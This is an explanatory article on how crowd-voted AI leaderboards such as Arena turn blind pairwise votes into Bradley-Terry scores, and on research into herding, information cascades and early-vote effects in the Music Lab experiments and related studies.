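# Herding, early votes and manipulation in crowd-voted rankings of AI models

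## How do public votes become a ranking of AI models?

A crowd-voted ranking of AI models orders the models by the preferences of the people who try them. Most of the entries are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Prompts such as "explain this contract to me" or "write a birthday poem" rarely have one correct reply, so an answer key is of little use. The operator of the ranking instead shows a visitor two replies to the same prompt, asks which is better, and combines a very large number of these votes into one score per model.

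The largest ranking of this kind is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described it as the go-to leaderboard for the most capable AI systems. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) observes that such rankings increasingly influence which models people adopt, and that readers often take them for stable estimates of skill. Those readers assume that voters judged the replies for themselves, that the order would be the same if other people had voted first, and that nobody voted just to push a favourite. Whether those assumptions are safe depends a good deal on how the site collects votes and turns them into a ranking.

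### One battle

Arena's unit of evidence is the battle, in which a user compares two models' answers to the same prompt and votes for one or for a tie. Suppose a visitor asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena picks two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows the two letters without naming the models. It reveals the names only after the visitor votes. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the visitor can then continue the conversation or start a new one. Either way, Arena picks a new pair of models for the next battle.

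According to Arena's *FAQ*, only blind votes, which users cast before the models' names appear, count toward the official ranking. The site also has a side-by-side mode, in which users compare two named models of their choice. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the scores. In a third mode, users chat with a single named model and don't vote. Arena excludes a good deal of usable data so that brand reputation doesn't influence the ranking.

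The procedure has a second protective feature. The visitor wrote the prompt and the models answered it on the spot, so nobody else has voted on those two answers and the visitor has no earlier votes to copy. By contrast, a newcomer looking at a song's download count or a restaurant's four hundred reviews can see how others responded before deciding.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The method gives each model a single number for its strength, and the gap between two numbers fixes the chance that one model beats the other. Oyarhoseini and colleagues write the strength of model *i* as θᵢ and the chance that it beats model *j* as

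P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Arena's scores, R, are the same strengths on a stretched scale familiar from chess, where one unit of θ comes to about 174 points:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A model that leads another by D points should win a share of their battles equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). That is about 51.4% for a lead of 10 points, 64% for 100 points and 91% for 400 points. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so they would not change if Arena added 1,000 points to every score.

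The top models appear fairly closely matched. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text ranking (Arena, 2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon in second with 1,520. A seven-point lead corresponds to 51 wins in 100 battles. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493 points, a gap at which the leader would be expected to win about 55 battles in 100.

Votes record only wins and losses, so a computer has to estimate the models' strengths from them. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives the probability of every recorded vote, and the computer searches for the set that makes those votes, taken together, most probable. The formula has no place for ties, so whoever fits it must choose a rule for them, commonly half a win to each side. With only two models, if A beats B in 64 of 100 battles, the best-fitting gap is 100 points.

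Suppose B also beats a third model, C, in 64 of 100 battles. The scores then put A 200 points above C and imply that A would win 76% of their battles, even if the two have never met. If they then meet 100 times and A wins only 70, no set of scores matches all three results. The best fit is a compromise that shrinks the gaps between A and B and between B and C from 100 points each to about 83. B has moved closer to both A and C because of battles it took no part in. Every vote on Arena can have this indirect effect, which is how a few thousand votes can place a new model among hundreds of others.

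A single score per model cannot show that one model writes better poems but worse code than another, so their ranking depends on what visitors happen to ask. Arena partly addresses this by publishing separate tables for expert prompts and for particular occupations. It also extends the Bradley-Terry fit to adjust for features of presentation, which it calls style control.

People often call Arena's scores Elo ratings, as did an older version of LMArena's *FAQ*. Elo ratings are updated after each battle, so they depend on the order of the battles, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the battles at once and gives the same result in any order.

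### Margins of error and tied ranks

A score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and a different set of visitors would have produced a slightly different one. Arena therefore prints a margin after each score. A score of 1526 ± 10 means a confidence interval from 1516 to 1536. These are 95% intervals, according to Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026). If the voting were rerun many times with new visitors from the same public, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited voting would produce.

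The rows below come from one undated snapshot of the text table on Arena.

| Raw rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 149 | Anthropic | 1414 ± 2 | 153,897 | 130–158 |
| 286 | Inception AI | 1305 ± 14 | 1,964 | 259–305 |

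The raw rank is just the model's place when one sorts by score. The rank spread is the more informative column. Arena defines its two ends as follows:

- best possible rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
- worst possible rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end

The first-place model's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No other interval lies entirely above 1536, so the model's best rank is 1. Only two rivals have intervals that extend above 1516 (the second model's reaches 1527 and the third's 1517), so its worst rank is 3. This calculation is deliberately cautious, because the worst case assumes that the model's true score is at the bottom of its interval while every rival's is at the top, which is unlikely.

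Arena treats two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap. Taken literally, this rule can tie models whose score intervals don't overlap. The first model's interval begins at 1516 and the fourth model's ends at 1513, so the first is very probably stronger. But they count as tied because their rank spreads, 1–3 and 3–10, share the number 3. Comparing the intervals is a better way to tell whether one model beats another, and looking at the gap between their scores is best.

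Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many votes, as the first two rows illustrate. If two models truly differed by 10 points and met only each other, with no ties, they would need about 4,600 battles before the 95% margin of error shrank to 10 points. Where many models are nearly equal, a model's rank can be uncertain even when its score is estimated precisely. The model in 149th place has more than 150,000 votes and a margin of two points, but its rank could be anything from 130 to 158.

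The margin also covers only chance variation in which visitors voted and what they asked. The calculation assumes that votes are honest and independent. If a tenth of the voters were copying others or working for a developer, more votes from the same mix of people would narrow the margin around the wrong score.

### Arena's size and business

Arena began in 2023 as a research project by Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, then graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation*. It has since become a company and raised $100 million from investors in May 2025, $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million that October.

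The October funding round valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). In January, Reuters had reported a valuation of $1.7 billion, three times the figure eight months earlier. Arena's revenue comes from a paid service, launched in September 2025, that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Its customers include companies whose models Arena ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualized revenue, the current pace of sales carried over a full year, had reached $100 million by June 2026, but that this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically.

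By November 22, 2026, the text ranking alone had 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. On April 11 it had 5,781,909 votes and 339 models, according to messengerbot.app's *Chatbot Arena Explicado* (2026), so votes grew by 60% in a little over seven months. Published totals for the whole site differ, presumably because they count different things. LMArena claimed 50 million votes across text, images, video, search and web design in *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026), while Constantin put the number of side-by-side evaluations at more than 10 million five months later. Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October funding.

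Constantin describes Arena as the leaderboard that every major AI lab uses. Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top fifteen places in the November text ranking. Differences of a few points decide who can announce a first place, so even a small distortion could matter commercially.

### Other rankings by popularity

Visitors to Arena also compare pictures, videos, edited images and working web pages, and in November 2026 Arena (2026) added a ranking for three-dimensional designs. The same statistical methods apply, but the judging is different. A person can choose between two pictures in a second or two, whereas finding an error in a summary of a contract takes some work.

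Arena also ranks agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Votes are only part of the evidence for this ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) mentions separate signals for agents, including one called Bash Reliability, after a common command language.

Counts of likes and downloads work differently from blind battles. Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files, displays both counts beside each model. Users can add to them without comparing two models, and they see the model's name and counts before choosing. Each choice then raises the count that the next user sees. Most research on popularity concerns counts of this sort, for songs, products or comments, and it applies more readily to download counts than to blind battles.

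### Herding, path dependence and vote rigging

Herding means following earlier choices instead of one's own judgement. For example, a programmer might try two speech-recognition models, find the second better, and still install the first because it has forty times as many downloads. The programmer is acting honestly, and may be right that thousands of other users know something a short trial did not reveal.

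Path dependence means that the final ranking of the same items depends on which votes happened to come first. For example, two copies of a model-sharing site might offer the same two equally good models and list the one with more likes at the top. On one copy, the first five visitors happen to like model X, and on the other they happen to like model Y. If X leads on the first copy a year later and Y leads on the second, the rankings differ because of chance early votes, since the models are equally good. Herding can produce this result, but so can a platform rule, such as listing the most-liked model first, even if no one consciously copies anyone else.

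Vote rigging means casting votes to change a chosen model's rank rather than to report a preference. For example, a developer might ask its staff to vote for the company's model whenever they recognise its replies, regardless of which reply is better. Rigging can work even if other voters aren't influenced by one another, and it can work late in a contest as well as early.

Chance alone can look like herding, the influence of early votes, or manipulation. When two equally good models meet 100 times, there is a more than one-in-three chance that one of them wins at least 55 battles. A 55 to 45 result corresponds to a gap of 35 points, about the distance between first and fifteenth place in the November ranking. An early leader that later sinks may therefore have been lucky in its first hundred votes, without any bandwagon or rigging. Showing that early votes caused later ones requires a comparison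 with what would have happened without them.

### Where earlier results can affect later ones

Blind voting removes the most direct influence on a voter's judgement, but many voters will have seen the public ranking. Because the models' names are revealed after each vote, regular users can also learn how each company's models write. A voter who guesses the name correctly is no longer effectively blind, and the model's reputation, including its earlier rank, can then influence the vote.

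Earlier results can also affect which models appear in battles. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a version of its sampling rules from April 2026, allowed new and leading public models to appear in extra battles, and a model is "leading" because of votes already cast. Arena reweights the battles when it computes the scores and says this keeps the scores unbiased however often a model appears. Extra battles would still give the favoured model a narrower margin of error.

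The calculation of scores is a third point where bias can enter the ranking. The Bradley-Terry fit, unlike an Elo rating, does not depend on the order of the votes, but old battles stay in the calculation and affect the scores of new models through shared opponents. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2026 the site introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models, programs that learn from past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. Any habit or bias among the earlier voters can pass into those scores before anyone new has voted.

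Finally, not every score is made public. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it enters the table. A developer may first test several private variants, which are unreleased versions that appear in battles under code names. Arena reports those results privately to the developer, who can see how each version scored before choosing which one to release.

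## Why can the first few choices decide what later people choose?

A few early choices can decide what everyone later chooses, even when each person reasons well and only wants the better option. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. General opinion favours A by 51% to 49%, and each person also has a private tip, which may be wrong. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person has a tip for B and can work out that the first had a tip for A. The two tips are equally reliable, so they cancel out, and the second person follows general opinion and goes to A.

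The second person would have gone to A whichever tip they had, so the third person learns nothing from that choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after them. All hundred people eat at A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have gone to B, and so would everybody else. Banerjee calls this harm to people who choose later a herd externality.

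The restaurant queue is an example of an information cascade, in which everyone rationally copies earlier choices, so new choices add no information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term and studied a version in which neither option starts as the favourite.

### A lead of two

Suppose a site offers two AI models, X and Y, and each is equally likely to be the better one. People arrive one at a time, try both briefly, and form a private impression that is right with probability *p*, which is above one half. Each person then installs one model. Later visitors see what earlier visitors installed, but not their impressions.

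- The first person has nothing else to go on and follows their own impression. Say they install X.
- The second person installs X if their impression also favours X. If it favours Y, the evidence is one against one, and we can assume that people break such ties with their own impression.
- If the first two people chose differently, their impressions cancel and the third person starts afresh. If both installed X, the third person knows of two impressions in its favour. Even someone who preferred Y now has two pieces of evidence against one, so X is better with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.6, copying is right 60% of the time and following one's own impression only 40%. The third person installs X whatever the trial showed.
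- The fourth person realises that the third would have installed X anyway, learns nothing from that choice, and faces the same decision.

Copying therefore begins as soon as one AI model leads by two installations, and in this theoretical model it never stops. A count of 1,000 installations to none would provide only as much evidence as two short trials.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same private impressions can produce opposite outcomes, depending on the order in which people arrive. If the first four people's impressions favor X, X, Y, Y, in that order, everyone installs X. If they favor Y, Y, X, X, everyone installs Y.

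### How often the crowd is wrong

To find the chance of a correct cascade, suppose X really is better and take the visitors two at a time. Both impressions are right with probability *p*², which starts a correct cascade. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², which starts a wrong one. Otherwise the two people disagree and the next pair starts again from level. The chance C of ending in the correct cascade therefore satisfies

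C = p² + 2p(1 − p)C

Solving for C gives

C = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 1 / (1 + z²), where z = (1 − p)/p

The table compares the chance of a wrong cascade with the error rates of one person acting alone and of a majority vote among 101 people who cannot see one another's choices.

| Accuracy of one impression | One person is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Cascade is wrong if a coin breaks ties | Majority of 101 is wrong |
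|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 40% | 43% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 31% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16% | 25% | under 0.01% |

Latecomers who see other people's choices do better than they would alone, but far worse than they could if the early choosers had each relied on their own impressions. This is because cascades start so soon. With *p* = 0.6, each pair of visitors has a 52% chance of starting one, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 2.5%.

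The coin column follows the original assumption of Bikhchandani and colleagues. It gives more errors because the second person sometimes joins the first against their own impression, and the third person cannot tell when this has happened. Real people seem closer to the other rule, under which people follow their own impression when the evidence is tied. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports laboratory experiments in which 85% of participants facing an exact tie did so.

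A cascade is also easy to break, however many people have joined it. One published test, as reliable as a single visitor's impression, would cut a lead of two back to one, and the next visitor would have reason to use their own judgement again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for signals that are right 75% of the time. Without public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises that figure to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

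### Popularity without inference

An early lead can last even when nobody takes popularity as a sign of quality. The standard illustration is an urn with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The urn now holds two balls of that colour and one of the other, so the second draw has a two-in-three chance of matching the first.

The same thing happens with downloads if two equally good models start with one user each and every newcomer installs the model that a randomly chosen user runs. Newcomers choose the popular model more often because they come across it more often, not because they infer that it's good. After 98 newcomers, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, and in about half of all runs one model has at least 75 of the 100 users. If newcomers chose by tossing a coin, a split that uneven would almost never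 occur.

This process is called cumulative advantage, because popular options get more attention, which makes them more popular. Unlike in a cascade, the shares don't have to go to all or nothing. They swing widely at first and then settle, because one more ball hardly changes an urn that already holds a thousand. Where they settle depends mostly on the early draws. Better information about quality would not help, since these newcomers never consult it.

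### When a wrong lead corrects itself

A distorted ranking self-corrects when it moves back towards what independent judges would have chosen. According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019), this can fail and leave an inferior option in the lead only if the next person chooses that option with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices.

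In a cascade, every newcomer picks the leading option, so its lead grows until outside information or someone willing to break ranks interrupts it. In the urn, the probability that a newcomer picks the leading option equals its share, so on average its lead stays the same. People who weigh both popularity and their own judgement fall below that threshold, so the lead shrinks. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would pick the worse option if left alone, but by chance 95% of the early choosers picked it. If newcomers settle halfway between the two figures, 55% of them pick it. Once the newcomers equal the early choosers in number, the option's overall share has fallen to 75%, and the next group picks it less than half the time.

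A worse model's early lead in the urn also disappears eventually if quality affects what people do after they notice a model. Suppose attention is proportional to the number of users, and 60% of those who try X install it, against 40% of those who try Y. X then gains share from any starting point. If Y begins with twice as many users, X should catch up by the time the total number of users has grown about fivefold. With rates of 51% and 49%, the total would have to grow about thirty-million-fold. An early lead between close rivals is therefore permanent in practice, even though it would eventually disappear in theory.

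The effect of early choices depends largely on how steeply attention rises with popularity. In the market model of *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015), a product's popularity signal is its market share raised to a power *r*. If *r* is between 0 and 1 and the site lists products in a fixed order, final shares depend only on quality. If *r* is above 1, one product often takes the whole market, and which one does depends on where the market starts. In the 60-against-40 example, *r* = 0.5 would bring X to about 69% from any start. With *r* = 2, Y would tend to pull further ahead whenever it held more than 60% of users. The order of the list also matters. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows that ordering the list by quality leads the best product to dominate, and argues that ordering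 it by popularity reinforces early success too much.

Experiments suggest that people copy less than the cascade model predicts. Goeree and colleagues had students privately draw a ball from one of two urns and then guess in turn which urn it was, with all earlier guesses on display. The ball indicated the correct urn five or six times in nine. Theory predicted that nearly every sequence of 20 or 40 guesses would end in an unbroken cascade, but only 25 of 322 did. In 84% of cases, the participant who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so the choice carried information about the urn. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, whereas correct cascades gave way to wrong ones less than 6% of the time. Cascades were much more durable when the ball was a better guide. In one extra session, where it was right three times in four, they held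 in 28 of 30 sequences.

Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies, including the Music Lab song-download experiments, and concluded that the influence of visible choices was too weak to sustain an inferior option. A new online experiment then compared the effects of showing popularity and restricting attention. Participants answered seven either-or questions, and the less preferred answer to each started with a false share of about 93%. When people saw the counts and could choose either answer, the preferred answer regained the majority on all seven questions.

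In another condition, each participant could choose only between the answers of two earlier participants picked at random. If those two agreed, the software automatically recorded their answer for the new participant. An answer's share then holds steady when the participants who have a choice split evenly, so a slight tendency to conform can keep the less preferred answer ahead. That answer locked in on two of the seven questions, where 54% and 55% of those with a choice picked it. This condition had only about 550 participants, but its results support van de Rijt's view that limits on what people see are a likelier cause of lasting lock-in than an urge to follow the crowd.

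### From one pair to a whole ranking

A ranking of AI models combines comparisons of many pairs, and errors on individual pairs may partly cancel. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) extends the cascade model to rankings of *n* items, which are assumed to have one true order. Each participant receives a random pair, gets a private signal about which item is better, sees every earlier answer on that pair, and announces an answer. Participants are fully rational and break ties with their own signal, so once one answer leads by two, everyone who later receives that pair repeats it. The formula above then applies to each pair separately.

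With 400 items there are 79,800 pairs. If every signal is right 60% of the time, about 24,600 pairs eventually become locked in the wrong order, and later participants can't correct them. The best item still wins about 276 of its 399 comparisons, while an item in the middle wins about 200. Chance typically shifts these totals by only about nine, so the two items are easy to tell apart. But the second-best item should win only about 0.4 fewer comparisons than the best, and more votes can't reveal so small a difference once the pairs are locked.

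Haddadan and Gao prove a general version of this result. After on the order of *n*² log *n* participants, all pairs have very probably locked, and existing sorting methods can then recover a list that contains the top items and grows only with the logarithm of *n*. They also prove that no method can reliably shrink this list to a fixed length using only ordinary participants, although adding a few who ignore the crowd removes this limit. The theorem gives only the list's growth rate, so the list may still be long for a particular ranking. In the example with 400 items, simply counting wins would require a list of about fifty to be fairly sure of including the best.

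Herding in the proofs depends on voters seeing earlier votes, which is the assumption that fails most plainly on Arena. Arena's voters see no earlier votes on the pair they are judging, so a two-vote lead can't make the third voter disregard their own judgment. Each honest blind vote can keep adding information about that pair. Other assumptions also fit Arena badly. Voters have different tastes and bring different tasks, so there may be no single true order to recover. The proofs also require every signal to be more accurate than a coin toss by some fixed margin, but Arena's top two models were almost evenly matched in November.

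The reassuring result about short lists does not necessarily apply to Arena either. It depends on the errors in different pairs being independent, so that a strong item that is unlucky in one comparison can make up for it in the others. If some of Arena's voters recognise the leading model and favour it for its reputation, they bias all of its battles in its favour, and combining more pairs would not cancel that error.

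## How strongly did visible popularity change outcomes in market experiments?

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether its bestseller would have won again with different early buyers. In 2004 and 2005, researchers at Columbia University got round this with Music Lab, a website that ran the same small music market many times in parallel. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported that success became more unequal and harder to predict when visitors could see what others had downloaded. Later work on the same data found that this distortion was shrinking by the time the experiments ended.

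### Eight copies of one market

Music Lab offered 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers drew the bands at random from a music-hosting site and dropped any with a sizeable following. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining bands. Visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, saw a menu of all 48 songs and could play as many as they liked. They rated each song from one to five stars while it played and could then download it for free.

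The software randomly assigned one in five visitors to an independent world, which showed only the names of the bands and songs. It randomly assigned the rest to one of eight other worlds, which also showed how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The independent world gave a measure of each song's appeal, and comparing the other eight showed how much the results of the same contest could vary.

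The team ran the whole design twice, with different layouts.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Participants in each world with counts | about 700 | about 700 |
| Participants in the independent world | 1,441 | 1,446 |
| Layout with counts | Grid, in a random order for each visitor | One column, most downloaded first |
| Average songs played per person | 3.8 | 3.6 |
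| Average downloads per person | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. In each experiment, all eight worlds with visible counts were more unequal than the independent world. Inequality was higher in experiment 2, which listed popular songs first, than in experiment 1.

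The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. A song with 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another contributes three percentage points. Some difference would arise by chance, so they also split the independent world into random halves, each about the size of one other world, and compared those. Two worlds that showed download counts differed more than two such halves did in over 99% of comparisons in experiment 1 and over 99.9% in experiment 2, because chance early downloads had led identical markets to different results.

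The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling appeal varied most in rank. The most appealing songs varied most in their share of downloads, so one could be a modest success in one world and a huge hit in another.

### Attention and judgement

Experiment 2 changed two things at once, because a popular song had both a high count and a place at the top of the page. People tend to click on the top items in a list, however it is ordered. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab with AI agents and recalculated the human results. They found that people strongly preferred higher positions, and concluded that social influence in the original experiment may have been substantially weaker than it looked.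 Part of the extra inequality in experiment 2 would then come from the platform's rule for ordering songs rather than from deference to other listeners.

Salganik and colleagues also recruited for the two experiments through different parts of the same website, so women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. They doubted that this difference mattered much, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two layouts.

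Hashemi and colleagues tested whether the downloads of the first 30 visitors in each world predicted later visitors' choices better than the songs' appeal did. They did when the songs appeared in a ranked list, but appeal was the better predictor when the songs appeared in a random grid. So about 4% of the visitors could set the direction of a market when their choices also determined the order of the page, but they had less power when their choices appeared only as download counts.

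The published totals suggest that the counts affected what people played more than what they thought of it. In experiment 1, 30% of plays led to a download in the worlds with counts, against 29% in the independent world. In experiment 2, the figures were 40% and 39%. These averages could hide opposite effects on popular and unpopular songs. But the typical visitor played just one of the 48 songs, so popularity could have a large effect on which song people chose before they had judged any.

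### A false chart

In Music Lab, popularity and quality usually went together, so a song could stay on top because of either. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, separated the two by showing visitors false download counts. They let a market with 48 songs run for a while, then reversed the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped download counts and positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. Later downloads added to the false counts. The experiment had 12,207 participants in total.

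For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Songs that the swap promoted got more downloads than their appeal warranted, and songs it demoted got fewer. But the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity. Salganik and Watts also found that visitors to the inverted markets downloaded fewer songs in total. A plausible reason is that many visitors tried songs near the top of the chart, didn't like them, and left without looking further down.

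Van de Rijt, whose theory of self-correction appeared in the previous section, later reanalysed the two inverted worlds and drew a more hopeful conclusion. The swap exchanged the counts of 24 pairs of songs. It favoured the less appealing song in 20 pairs, and in all 20 that false advantage shrank before the experiment ended. The song that had started at the top faced the greatest disadvantage, because visitors had to scroll down the whole page to find it. Among the second half of visitors after the swap, it still beat the song that had taken its place, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

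The two accounts are compatible because a weak song can gain many downloads it would not otherwise have had and still lose ground to a better one. Whether the damage matters depends on how long people use the ranking before it recovers.

### Did the original worlds correct themselves?

The strongest reading of Music Lab is that early luck can turn an ordinary song into a lasting hit. That requires the gap between popularity and appeal to persist as more people choose. Van de Rijt tested this by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent world. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

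The correlation with the independent ranking rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Hashemi and colleagues calculate that the average rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in experiment 1 and from 0.58 to 0.66 in experiment 2. Even visitors who saw no download counts would not match the independent ranking perfectly, because an average world had fewer than 20 downloads per song in experiment 1 and only slightly more in experiment 2. Van de Rijt therefore drew samples of the same size from the independent world as a benchmark. In the later half, the correlation for these samples reached 0.79 in experiment 1 and 0.75 in experiment 2.

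Recovery was almost complete with the random grid but only partial with the ranked list. The gap to the benchmark narrowed from about 0.26 to 0.09, and about half of that narrowing came from a fall in the benchmark itself. One world in experiment 2 moved slightly in the wrong direction. In both halves, a song with no special success elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that led all seven other worlds. Van de Rijt could not tell whether this was noise or a real case of an inferior song locking in its lead.

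Salganik and colleagues had interpreted the same experiments differently. They plotted inequality and unpredictability as visitors arrived, saw both level off, and judged that more participants would probably not have changed the results much. But their measures used running totals, which include every early download, so the totals can barely change even while new choices move steadily towards the better songs. Van de Rijt looked only at the new choices in each half, which is a more sensitive test of where a market is heading. Neither analysis can show where the worlds would have ended up, and songs of similar appeal were still in different orders when the experiments stopped.

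Visible download counts can even help a market correct early mistakes. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors, faced with 48 unknown songs, often missed the best ones and downloaded the best of the few they happened to play. Later visitors used the counts to decide what to play, and because the popular songs were mostly good, they found better music. On this account, the counts are an imperfect guide to quality but become more accurate as more people use them.

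People also resist popularity more when the difference in quality is obvious. Van de Rijt's reanalysis includes a wine tasting that Willer and colleagues ran in 2009. Participants tasted three samples after seeing fake ratings attributed to four earlier tasters. Two samples were the same wine, and 66% of participants preferred the one with the higher fake ratings, counting ties as half. The third was that wine with vinegar added. The fake ratings put it above one of the clean samples, but only 17% of participants agreed with that order. Popularity has most of its effect between options of similar quality, where a wrong order also harms users least, though it may matter a great deal to their makers.

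### Random gifts on real websites

Music Lab was an artificial market with free songs and no advertising. To test whether early luck matters on real sites, van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil (2014) gave successes to randomly chosen recipients on four of them. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes these successes as donations on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, favourable ratings on the review site Epinions, awards to editors on Wikipedia, and signatures on the petition site Change.org. Because the recipients were chosen at random, they were on average no more deserving than those who got nothing.

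The clearest effect was on Kickstarter, where 70% of projects that received a gift went on to attract a donation from someone else, compared with 39% of those that received none. These figures come from *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success*, which quotes University College London's announcement. Wikipedia editors who received an award were also more likely to receive further awards from others.

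Later support did not grow in proportion to the number of gifts. In a second study on Kickstarter and Epinions, the team gave some recipients one donation or rating and others four. Van de Rijt's later figures for Kickstarter imply that projects with one gift drew about 4.3 times as many later donations as projects with none. Projects with four gifts drew more than projects with one, but less than twice as many, and that difference was not statistically significant. On Epinions, reviews with one gift received about 30% more favourable ratings than reviews with none, while reviews with four gifts did slightly worse than reviews with one.

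This pattern doesn't fit the urn process of the previous section, in which an option with four times the users attracts four times the newcomers. The first success seems instead to remove a doubt, because a project with no backers may look abandoned or suspect, and one donation is enough to change that. The gifts on Kickstarter helped projects get started but made no detectable difference to how many reached their funding goal.

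The petition result was weaker. The team added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, while the others gained 1.74. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079), so *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with more petitions and added more signatures to each treated petition.

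This time van de Rijt and colleagues wrote 400 petitions themselves, all about economic inequality in the United States, and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. Even 59 was too few to put a petition on the site's front page or its list of popular petitions, so the added signatures could only influence people who had already found the petition. One person signed 321 of the 400, so the researchers also did a separate count of people who signed only one. Petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 from these people, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The trend was statistically significant but tiny, at roughly one extra signature for every 150 added by the researchers' volunteers. It was no longer significant when the count included repeat signers.

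An earlier experiment by Margetts and colleagues, which van de Rijt also reanalysed, used a much larger contrast and had a similarly small effect. Showing people that a petition had more than a million signatures, rather than fewer than a hundred, raised the share willing to sign from 62% to 67%. A high count seems to persuade few people who are already looking at an option and know what it is. It probably has more effect by drawing people to the option in the first place.

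### Agreement without accuracy

Songs and petitions have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether influence makes a crowd less accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) instead put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, depending on the question, the students saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual estimates.

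When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged and their confidence rose, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Sometimes the range of answers narrowed around a wrong value, leaving the truth near its edge or outside it. Lorenz and colleagues warned that an outsider who consulted such a group could mistake its agreement for evidence.

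Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the individual students had improved. Both sides can be right, and an identity that Lorenz and colleagues cite shows why:

(error of the group's average)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the estimates

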